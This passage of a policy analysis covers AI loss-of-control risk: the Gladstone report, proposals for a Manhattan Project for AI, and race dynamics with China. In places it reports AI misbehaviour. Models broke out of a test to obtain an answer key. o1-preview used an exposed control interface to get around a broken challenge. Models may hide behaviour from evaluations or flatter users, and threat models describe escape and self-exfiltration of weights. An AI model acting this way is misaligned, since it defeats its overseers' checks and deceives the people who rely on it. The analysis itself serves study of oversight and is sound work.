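4. If such a system's abilities broadly exceed those of people, they may be unable to stop it, and its pursuit of resources would cause large-scale destruction as a side effect.

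Experiments support the first two steps. In 2023, theoretical results supported the third, as did simulations in which simple agents moved towards positions that left them more options. The fourth is an extrapolation, and the claim that physical destruction would "necessarily" follow is overstated, since that depends on what the system can reach and how early people notice. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 fit the first step best, because they were seeking an answer key, not survival.

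Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the full report in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), objected that the argument covers only loss of control through misalignment. He noted that people might also hand over control step by step because competitors who did so were winning. The survey discusses a gradual transfer of corporate management to AI but doesn't include it in its list of priorities.

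They had a diplomatic reason to keep alignment on that list. In the survey, they argue that fear of weaponization encourages an arms race, whereas fear of misalignment encourages cooperation, because developers are at risk from their own systems' failures. If they are right, the two dangers push foreign policy in opposite directions, and a plan that always mentions them together hides this conflict. There was also a tactical reason to pair them. Mowshowitz observes that many national security officials can picture only concrete scenarios, often involving a foreign enemy, so anyone briefing them has to stress such threats even if most of the danger lies elsewhere. But officials who are persuaded by the threat of a foreign enemy may adopt only the measures against that enemy.

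### What the interviews contributed

The new evidence came from inside the companies. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one employee described a lax approach to safety, driven by a wish not to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. Technical staff at several companies thought their security would not withstand a sophisticated attacker's sustained attempt to steal their models. A person with direct knowledge of one company said it was gaming its safety tests.

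Gladstone also asked staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Gladstone warned that the figures were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which was the more likely outcome even under the highest estimate.

This material is suggestive but hard to weigh. The employees were anonymous, and Jeremie Harris told TIME that many expected to lose their influence over decisions if they spoke publicly. Mowshowitz, who already shared the authors' alarm, noted that a sceptic could say the quoted staff were the three most worried people out of two hundred. A count of how many interviewees thought their company was unprepared would have been more convincing than the quotations.

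### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which address different dangers. Harris and colleagues begin with interim safeguards that the president could order within one to three years. An AI Observatory would monitor the field, a task force would oversee mandatory safeguards for developers, and the government would put controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, including exports. The domestic safeguards address both loss of control and misuse. Export controls mainly restrain rivals, although the authors justify them as a way to gain time for domestic regulation.

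The next part of the plan is government preparedness. Agencies would train their staff, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and develop an "indications and warning" framework for AI incidents. These measures would help against both loss of control and misuse, and they are the least burdensome part of the plan because they don't slow anyone down.

The research proposals address loss of control most directly. Harris and colleagues want the government to fund alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and to develop safety and security standards. They also warn regulators against relying on evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. A test can reveal a capability but cannot prove its absence, and a developer who knows the questions can tune a model to hide its behaviour.

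For the longer term, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to make rules and issue licences. Developers would face civil and criminal liability. According to TIME, publishing the weights of a powerful model could lead to prison. Mowshowitz describes the agency's emergency powers as ranging from suspending a licence to imposing a general moratorium, with companies able to sue for their losses if the order proved unjustified. Limits on training and orders to stop guard against loss of control, while the ban on publishing weights mainly guards against misuse and foreign copying.

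Under the last part, an international treaty would set common safeguards and an International AI Agency would verify them, which would address loss of control in every country that joins. The United States and its allies would also run a joint regime to limit the spread of AI technology, a measure aimed at rivals. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign the treaty if it were outside the joint regime, and found no answer in the report.

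### One threshold in numbers

The licensing scheme sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Mowshowitz gives the thresholds in the report's example.

| Tier | Training operations | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developers check the model's score on a broad knowledge exam; 70 percent moves it up a tier |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | A leak of the weights counts as irreversible and a possible national security risk |
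| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now |

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an outside estimate. That is about twice the Tier 4 threshold, so on these numbers the scheme would have banned a product already in wide use. In TIME's account of the example, however, the ban starts just above GPT-4. The European Union also has a threshold at 10²⁵, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes, but exceeding it triggers regulatory scrutiny rather than a ban. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the figures were illustrations of how a regulator might calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

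The authors' reasoning starts from "breakout time", which is how long an actor would need to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. Their example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. A rough calculation shows how little hardware that would allow. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the actor could perform no more than

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.7 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

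An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, roughly 1,100 chips would be enough. Better algorithms shrink the margin further, since halving the operations needed would cut 18 months to nine. To address this, Harris and colleagues suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might be unworkable.

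Breakout time is how long a rival or a criminal group would need to catch up, and so how long a government has to prepare. It does not measure whether the leading system can be controlled. Only the upper limit on training addresses control, and that limit depends on a guess about the scale at which control fails.

### Praise, charges of hype and doubts about feasibility

Early readers in the AI safety community liked the report's ambition. One of them, who had read the summary and skimmed the rest, called it detailed and concrete in *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was less enthusiastic. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), he saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats.

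The sharpest doubts were about whether the recommendations were feasible. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. He expected policy to keep using compute thresholds to trigger monitoring and reporting, as it already did. He also asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe in response to the proposed ban on publishing model weights. Edouard Harris said the ban was extremely challenging to recommend and that the team had looked for ways to avoid recommending it.

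Mowshowitz thought the plan's structure was right but its thresholds were far too low, and he put the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban at 10²⁷. He considered prison reasonable for developers who defied an order to stop, but wanted the offences cut back and defined more tightly. He also faulted the report for omitting what he considered the best arguments against regulation, that governments reliably botch it and that large companies learn to use it to their own advantage. These omissions are serious because the plan would give one agency the power to halt an industry.

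Beall left Gladstone and launched a political fundraising group for AI safety legislation on the day the report came out. This gave sceptics grounds to read the findings as advocacy, though it does not make them wrong.

### What the government adopted

Several US policies resemble the report's recommendations, and most of them predate the report. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, the month of the tender. Biden issued his order four months before Gladstone delivered its report, and a White House spokesperson praised the order when asked about the report. The Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test models.

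By October 2024 the institute had begun testing major models before release, under agreements with two developers, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The Energy Department was using its own tools to test whether models could endanger nuclear security. This work carried out the 2023 order, so the Gladstone report probably didn't prompt it. Harris and colleagues had also advised regulators not to rely heavily on this kind of safeguard.

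Chip controls went furthest. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power that look much like the supply regime in the plan. The rules grew out of an export policy that was already more than two years old. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, they provoked a backlash from allies, and President Trump rescinded them in favour of promoting American AI abroad.

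Congress never created the licensing agency. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a single federal standard that would override state AI laws. Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy* (2026) describes the proposal as a recommendation without legal force of its own. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about whether the nonproliferation bureau had added AI to its list. No official is publicly known to have credited any measure to the Gladstone report. The report may have changed minds in unrecorded briefings, but it had no apparent effect on public events.

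Gladstone itself went on to study how a government project to build superintelligence might work, in 2025.

### Planning for an emergency

Later researchers took up emergency planning, the part of the plan that needed no new regulator. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Akash Wasil and co-authors (2024) drew on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing the form or date of the next crisis. They examined whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three scenarios: a powerful system becomes able to escape human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They recommended that the government improve its monitoring of AI progress and prepare response plans, including plans for worst cases.

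RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published two studies in 2025. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Elika Somani and co-authors, follows an incident from detection through escalation to containment. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and on which warning signs matter, such as deception or attempts at self-replication. It also calls for settled procedures for who tells whom, and for containment measures prepared in advance. Agreeing on a definition will be hard because existing ones differ widely. An agency that waits until a system is unrecoverable before declaring an emergency will be too late to respond effectively.

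In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd identify five problems: decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who gain the means to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with their own agency, and instability between states. They offer the list as a common language and a way to judge competing strategies, and ask officials to plan for several possible futures. Loss of control falls under the fourth problem. The list nominally gives it the same standing as the others, but a strategy of racing to develop the new weapons in the first problem could make it worse.

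Governments have acted on little of this. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race* (available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), comes closest. It includes a research programme on AI control and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and recommends that federal guides to cyber incident response cover AI. Those guides address failures and attacks that disrupt important services. Responders can restore a hospital network from backups, but they would need different skills and legal powers to deal with a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

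*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, outlines the indications and warning framework that Gladstone wanted the government to coordinate. No agency has publicly gone as far. The paper's contributors include Steven Kelly, formerly of the White House National Security Council staff. Such a framework also needs someone with the authority to act when a warning level rises, and practitioners in the institute's survey pointed to this as a gap.

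### The four questions

The Gladstone report, which a security bureau paid for, explicitly named loss of control. Officials distanced themselves from its conclusions. The report's proposals included licences, emergency orders to stop and a ceiling on training. These would have bound American companies more tightly than the measures the government had in place for domestic developers, which were reporting duties and voluntary testing.

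Few resources went into the report or its proposals. The contract cost $250,000, and the proposed agency was never created. The government did fund testing and later control research, but under policies with no visible connection to the report.

The Gladstone report accepted that its rules would make American companies somewhat less competitive, and argued that this was necessary to stop ignoring the danger. The government never adopted the rules, so it never had to decide whether to waive them for the sake of speed. That makes displacement hard to show, because there is no record of officials dropping a safeguard and citing a rival as the reason. The report's proposals are a clear attempt at absorption, and they show that national security language can be used to argue for restraint at home. The attempt failed in government, where a ceiling on domestic training gained no backing after the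 report appeared, although chip controls already had strong backing before it.

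## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. From 1942 the US Army ran it in secret and with almost unlimited funds. Since 2024 several writers and officials have proposed a similar effort for AI, mostly in order to beat China. Under such a project, the government would sponsor the systems that people might lose control of. Its planners could make alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, an objective, a budget line or a condition for proceeding, or they could leave it out.

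### Aschenbrenner and the lead over China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting superintelligence by about 2030. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the project to resemble defence contracting more than nationalisation. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

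Aschenbrenner argues for a single project partly on safety grounds. Competing companies may rush through the period when AI systems do most AI research, even if some of them would rather slow down. A single project with a clear lead over China could "spend some of our lead" on safety problems. But the lead lasts only while nobody can steal the model weights, and Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company can keep out Chinese intelligence.

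Suppose the project is twelve months ahead of China. Its directors could delay a training run for three months to investigate a worrying result and still be nine months ahead. If Chinese spies have copied the weights, the lead is close to zero and the same delay would put the United States behind.

Aschenbrenner treats alignment as a goal of the project and a reason for having one, but not as a condition for proceeding. He describes the hardest case, in which measurements of alignment are ambiguous, a three-month delay might clear them up, and new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He gives no rule for what the project should do then, and hopes only for a chain of command serious enough to choose well. He is not confident that a government would be competent at this, though he thinks startups would be worse, and he concedes that hardly anyone has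 worked out how to organise such a project.

The plan's weak point is that someone must be willing to give up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war, and directors who agree with him will find it hard to give up three months over an ambiguous measurement. Some critics call this the Manhattan Trap, and others object that he turns a danger to all of humanity into a contest between nations.

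### The Commission's first recommendation

The idea reached Congress five months later. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations, the first of which was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security.

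The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked for the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of almost all others. They attached no safety condition to either measure and did not mention alignment or control in the recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, not for this recommendation separately.

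The commissioners offered little evidence of a race. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race to build it. He also noted that it defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which leaves the programme's goal unclear. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter behind the recommendation, found that the United States led in AI models and that China was having "mixed success" in AI.

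Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, relied less on evidence about China's plans. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, which supported his view of China's abilities, though not of its intentions.

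The same reasoning would apply to loss of control, where waiting for confirmation could do even more harm, but Kuiken did not apply it there. When Axios asked whether the commission had considered that people might lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. He addressed who should own AGI but not whether the owner could control it.

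The commissioners also did not explain what the United States would do after winning. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, argued that other countries would start racing once they knew that AGI was possible, and asked how Washington would use the year or two before they caught up. Without an answer, it is hard to weigh the race's benefits against its risks. Others in Washington were also enthusiastic about a race. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from SCSP, a think tank that works on technology competition, urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the AGI competition with China.

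### Gladstone's plan for a superintelligence project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI proposed licences and a ceiling on AI training in 2024. The next year, they turned to the design of a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They wanted to know how a project could succeed in case the government suddenly decided it needed one, but they did not recommend one outright.

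Control is a major topic in the study, partly for a military reason. Harris and Harris want the project to produce AI-powered "denial capabilities", whose details they redacted, and these would be useless if they behaved unpredictably. They also describe a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. When a bug kept the target computer from starting, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. Most of the 12 current and former researchers they asked about superintelligence put the chance of losing control of it between 10 and 80 percent.

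Their safeguards are more concrete than anything in Aschenbrenner's essay.

- Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve a training run likely to produce dangerous capabilities.
- A full-time expert on control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over development and deployment.
- Staff would try to keep AI agents inside secure systems and watch for attempts to copy their own weights out. If tests showed that a model was good at manipulating people, nobody could query it alone.
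- Researchers would have legal protection when they gave project leaders a less favourable assessment than their managers did.
- The government would pay for much of the control research, because investors have little reason to.

Harris and Harris also want the project to be able to halt if spies break in, if oversight is failing, or if technical results suggest that people cannot control a superintelligence. They budget for alignment and nominally make it a condition for proceeding. The condition is vague because they set no threshold for the technical results and do not say who could order a halt over others' objections.

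The race with China also works against concern about losing control. The proposal calls a substantial lead the project's top priority, seeks to balance control against an "imperative for speed", and warns against letting "fear of failure" hold the country back. It acknowledges that if the project came close to superintelligence without the tools to control it, pushing on could do more harm than good, and it suggests building the narrowest useful systems in the meantime. It also considers a close finish in which nobody trusts the control techniques, but redactions in the public version hide its recommendation for that case, so outsiders cannot judge the most important part of the plan.

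Their view of China has hardened since 2024, when they and Mark Beall proposed an international treaty. They now report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they would rely on technical means of verification that do not yet exist. In the meantime the project would actively delay Chinese AI work, including through offensive operations. They acknowledge that planting hidden flaws in a rival's models could itself cause a loss of control. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a rival proposal, would use the threat of sabotage to deter such projects altogether.)

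### The Genesis Mission

Officials whom Harris and Harris consulted convinced them that the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, was the most likely owner of a national project. In November 2025 President Trump gave the department a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission. In the executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and described the country as in a race for global dominance in AI.

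The order's mandate is narrower than the comparison suggests and includes no instruction to build AGI. The department has to build a platform that connects its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, and use it to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 240 days to review laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on one of the challenges.

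It contains nothing about loss of control either. Its security provisions cover classified information, supply chains, cyberattacks, export controls and the vetting of users. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships, among other things, but not accidents or unexpected behaviour by AI agents. The word "aligned" describes only agencies and research that fit national objectives.

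The omission is not alarming for most Genesis projects. A model that predicts an enzyme's shape may be wrong, but it is unlikely to escape its operators' control. The omission matters more for the AI agents that will automate research and run equipment, since their errors could have physical effects. The administration had also included research on AI control in its July 2025 action plan, so the officials who drafted the order may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere.

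The programme grew quickly but is short of money for its goals. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work. Harris and Harris expected a superintelligence project to cost well over $300 billion a year, so the Senate's figure is less than 0.2 percent of that.

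The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards totaling $159 million, which brought the first year's portfolio to 297 projects. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators autonomously. The White House had begun using "super intelligence" in September to refer to AI in general, so the title does not mean that the department has started to build superintelligence.

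In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, mission director Darío Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research. That dispute is about how to divide a science budget, and nothing in it suggests that anyone took money from work on AI control.

By early December 2026 the federal government had not announced a project to build AGI, and Genesis was the closest thing to one. This does not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028.

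### How the wartime project handled its own dangers

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and other physicists checked the problem before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

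They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy released.

If the factor stays above 1, the air cools faster than the reaction can heat it, and the burning dies out. The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate far above any they thought plausible. Even then the factor never fell below about 1.6. It reached that minimum at a temperature of about 10 million electronvolts, or

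10⁷ × 11,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ degrees,

which is roughly a thousand times hotter than the centre of a fission bomb.

The calculation could settle this question because it concerned one physical process with known ways of gaining and losing energy. The physicists could use a pessimistic value for the number they didn't know and still get a reassuring answer. They could not rule out a process nobody had thought of, and they asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their caution was reasonable, since in 1954 American weapon designers predicted about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

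Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research on plutonium, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. By his account, the project would have stopped if that risk had been too high, despite the race with Germany. But he wrote this years after the war, and the project never had to stop for this reason because scientists calculated that the risk was low enough to proceed.

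The scientists were less careful with a danger they understood well. Plutonium sustains a chain reaction when enough of it is close together, or when surrounding material reflects enough neutrons back into it. At Los Alamos they measured how close a core was to sustaining one by moving the reflecting material by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working at night with only a guard present, dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto a core and received a fatal dose of radiation. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a beryllium shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then ended hand assembly and ran the experiments by remote control.

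Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so the race to finish the bomb cannot fully explain them. Habits formed during that race continued after it ended, even after one person had died.

### Why nobody can do the same calculation for AI

Nobody has an equation for misaligned AI comparable to the energy balance in LA-602. Developers can measure how much computing power goes into a model and how well it performs on tests, but no known law connects these quantities to the goals the model will pursue. The 10 to 80 percent that researchers gave Harris and Harris is a range of opinions, and no calculation could turn it into a safety factor.

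Pessimistic assumptions do not help in the same way either. Konopinski and his co-authors could assume the worst about nitrogen and show that the fire would still go out. The worst assumption about a superintelligence is that it will try to escape and is more capable than its guards, which offers no reassurance. The method has some use for weaker systems, because engineers can assume that a model is hostile and test their safeguards by trying to get it past them.

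Those tests are more like the criticality experiments, in which scientists approached a dangerous point in small steps, measuring as they went. The comparison supports working at a distance and stopping early. Like the comparison with bombs, it fails if a model acts differently when it detects a test. Harris and Harris add that some lessons from weaker systems will not carry over to superintelligence. A project could therefore collect a lot of evidence and still lack the kind of answer the physicists had before the first explosion.

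### Would a single project be safer?

The best safety argument for centralisation is that one organisation can stop more easily than several rivals. If five companies are racing, each may expect the others to continue if it pauses. A merged project removes that problem within one country. It can also fund control research that earns no profit, and some of the barriers that keep spies from stealing the model's weights would also make it harder for the model to send out its own weights.

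Harris and Harris concede that an American national project would use too much electricity to hide, and that China would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. A national project could therefore replace a race between companies with one between states, which have fewer courts and regulators above them. States would also have more reason than companies to regard a pause as a military loss.

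Secrecy can harm safety more directly. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in a memoir that the army had kept the staff of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from learning how the bomb worked. They were storing uranium solutions in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because they did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them more effective. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety until officers let the plant's engineers know enough to protect themselves. The story rests largely on Feynman's memory, but any secret AI project would have a similar problem, because the people best placed to notice a flaw may lack the clearance to learn that it matters.

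Staff told Harris and Harris that some AI companies also kept information from the government, filtering what they reported and discouraging researchers from speaking to officials. A government project with cleared inspectors and protected whistleblowers might therefore let officials learn more about the work than they can now, even if independent scientists lost access to it. This would be an improvement only if the inspectors could delay the work and did not answer to the people responsible for finishing it.

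Large projects also become hard to stop once they are under way. Gwern notes that the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders had reason to know that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. By then they had built the factories, and the war with Japan gave them another reason to finish. An AI project with trillions of dollars behind it would face similar pressure to continue, and its directors could always cite uncertainty about China.

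Centralisation makes a halt easier to carry out but may make the project's leaders less willing to order one. It is justified on safety grounds only if somebody outside the management has the power to stop the work, and the government sets up that power before the race gets close. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes a similar approach. It assumes that the government has taken direct control and identifies seven features that would reduce the risks.

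### The four questions

| Question | Aschenbrenner | The Commission | Harris and Harris | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named? | Yes, as one reason for the project | No | Yes, at length | No |
| Binds own systems? | A chain of command, without specific limits | No | Containment, joint approval and a power to halt | Ordinary security rules |
| Resources? | Time, if leaders choose to spend the lead | Money and priority for building AGI | Public money and computing power for control research | Money for science, none set aside for control |
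| Survives speed? | Left to the leaders' judgement | Not considered | Possibly, but without a threshold | Not tested |

Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers are trying to absorb concern about losing control of AI into a security project. Both plans are fragile because they justify the project by the need to stay ahead, then rely on its leaders to give up some of that lead. Harris and Harris go further towards solving this problem, because an independent control expert and a power to halt would at least make it someone's job to object.

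The Commission comes closest to displacing concern about loss of control. Its omission of the subject would prove little alone, because it had no earlier work on it to abandon, but Kuiken answered a direct question about control by pointing to China. Genesis neither clearly absorbs nor clearly displaces the concern. It used the Manhattan Project's prestige to promote a science programme, and there is no record of officials removing a safeguard to speed it up. Still, Trump invoked a race for dominance and ordered extensive protection against spies and hackers without ordering any check on whether people could control the AI agents.

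## Whether racing a rival pushes safety aside

Critics of race talk expect officials who see AI as a contest with another state to answer questions about control by pointing to the rival, as Michael Kuiken did. Their reasoning is the main argument that national security framings displace concern about losing control of AI, and it has four steps.

1. Officials conclude that AI will decide which country is the most powerful.
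2. A rival state becomes the main threat, because it might build the best systems first.
3. Delay becomes dangerous, because the rival could use the time to catch up or pull ahead.
4. Safety work that costs time loses to work that saves it.

If racing a rival pushes safety aside, officials will probably keep protections against spies, because these help a country stay ahead. They are most likely to neglect tests that delay a release and research that might end in a decision not to build something, and these measures also do the most to prevent loss of control.

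Competition between companies offers some evidence for the last step. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, collects it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but they cannot explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

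This happened while American companies were mostly competing with one another, so a race with China would add to the existing pressure.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these premises make a race self-defeating, because it would risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

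Racing creates a risk of war because a state that expects another country's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading state to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it is not racing. The leader might hide the project, but the data centres it needs are too large to hide easily. Or the rival might think it can still win, but then it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

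Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give its builder a decisive advantage over rivals, losing control of it would be both more likely and more dangerous, though they take no position on the overall probability. A system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals would have time to copy, steal or attack a slower project. Control methods are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement, because a method that works on one system may not work on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find another. A race makes this worse by drawing money and staff away from control research.

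Even an obedient superintelligence would give a few officials or executives an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country. Americans might lose their liberal democracy by building a superintelligence to defend it, particularly if the project worked fast and in secret.

The argument is aimed at people who accept the premises. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an official who expects AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces gradually can want an American lead without racing to superintelligence. But that official also has less reason to fear delay, because three months of extra testing matters little if the advantage builds up over decades. If the advantage is sudden and decisive, losing control of the system would be a disaster for the winner. Someone who wants to skip the testing must therefore also believe that the chance of losing control is very small.

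### A race in numbers

How small it must be depends on what each outcome is worth. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a government values winning the race alone at 10, mutual restraint at 8, a rival's victory at −10 and loss of control at −100, whoever causes it. Let *p* be the chance that a state racing alone loses control. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

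Restraint is worth 8, so racing is the better choice only if 10 − 110*p* > 8, which requires *p* to be below 2/110, or about 1.8 percent.

If only the rival races, it either wins, which is worth −10, or loses control, which is worth −100. Restraint is therefore worth −10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*. If both race and each is equally likely to win, victory and defeat cancel out, and racing is worth −100*r*, where *r* is the chance that either side loses control. With *p* at 5 percent, restraint is worth −14.5, so racing is the better choice as long as *r* is below 14.5 percent, as it is in the table, which sets *r* at 10 percent.

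| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own state holds back** | 8 | −14.5 |
| **Own state races** | 4.5 | −10 |

Each state does best by doing what the other does, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a race are each stable once both sides expect them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The illustration becomes a prisoner's dilemma if *p* falls to 1 percent, because racing against a restrained rival is then worth 8.9, more than mutual restraint.

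A government facing the values in the table has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. If that chance is *q*, restraint pays when

8*q* − 14.5(1 − *q*) > 4.5*q* − 10(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 56 percent.

Katzke and Futerman's own numbers are more encouraging. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will too is above one in nine, which fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But this low threshold depends on a state losing little by being the only one to hold back. It loses 1 in their example and 4.5 in the table. A government that believes falling behind would be fatal needs much more confidence that its rival will hold back.

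Verification can also help when one side is not very worried about losing control. With *p* at 1 percent, cheating in secret is worth 8.9, compared with 8 for restraint. But if inspectors exposed the cheating early and the rival responded by racing, the cheater would be in a two-sided race, which is worth −2 if *r* is 2 percent. The two governments therefore do not have to agree about the danger if each can see what the other is doing.

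Researchers disagree about whether rivals could detect each other's work on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would rely on satellites to spot large data centres, backed by whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. They acknowledge that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, a problem described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than AI in general, because a project to build it would look different from civilian work and the economy would not yet depend on the result. Their reasoning draws on earlier work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful about AI as a whole. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical.

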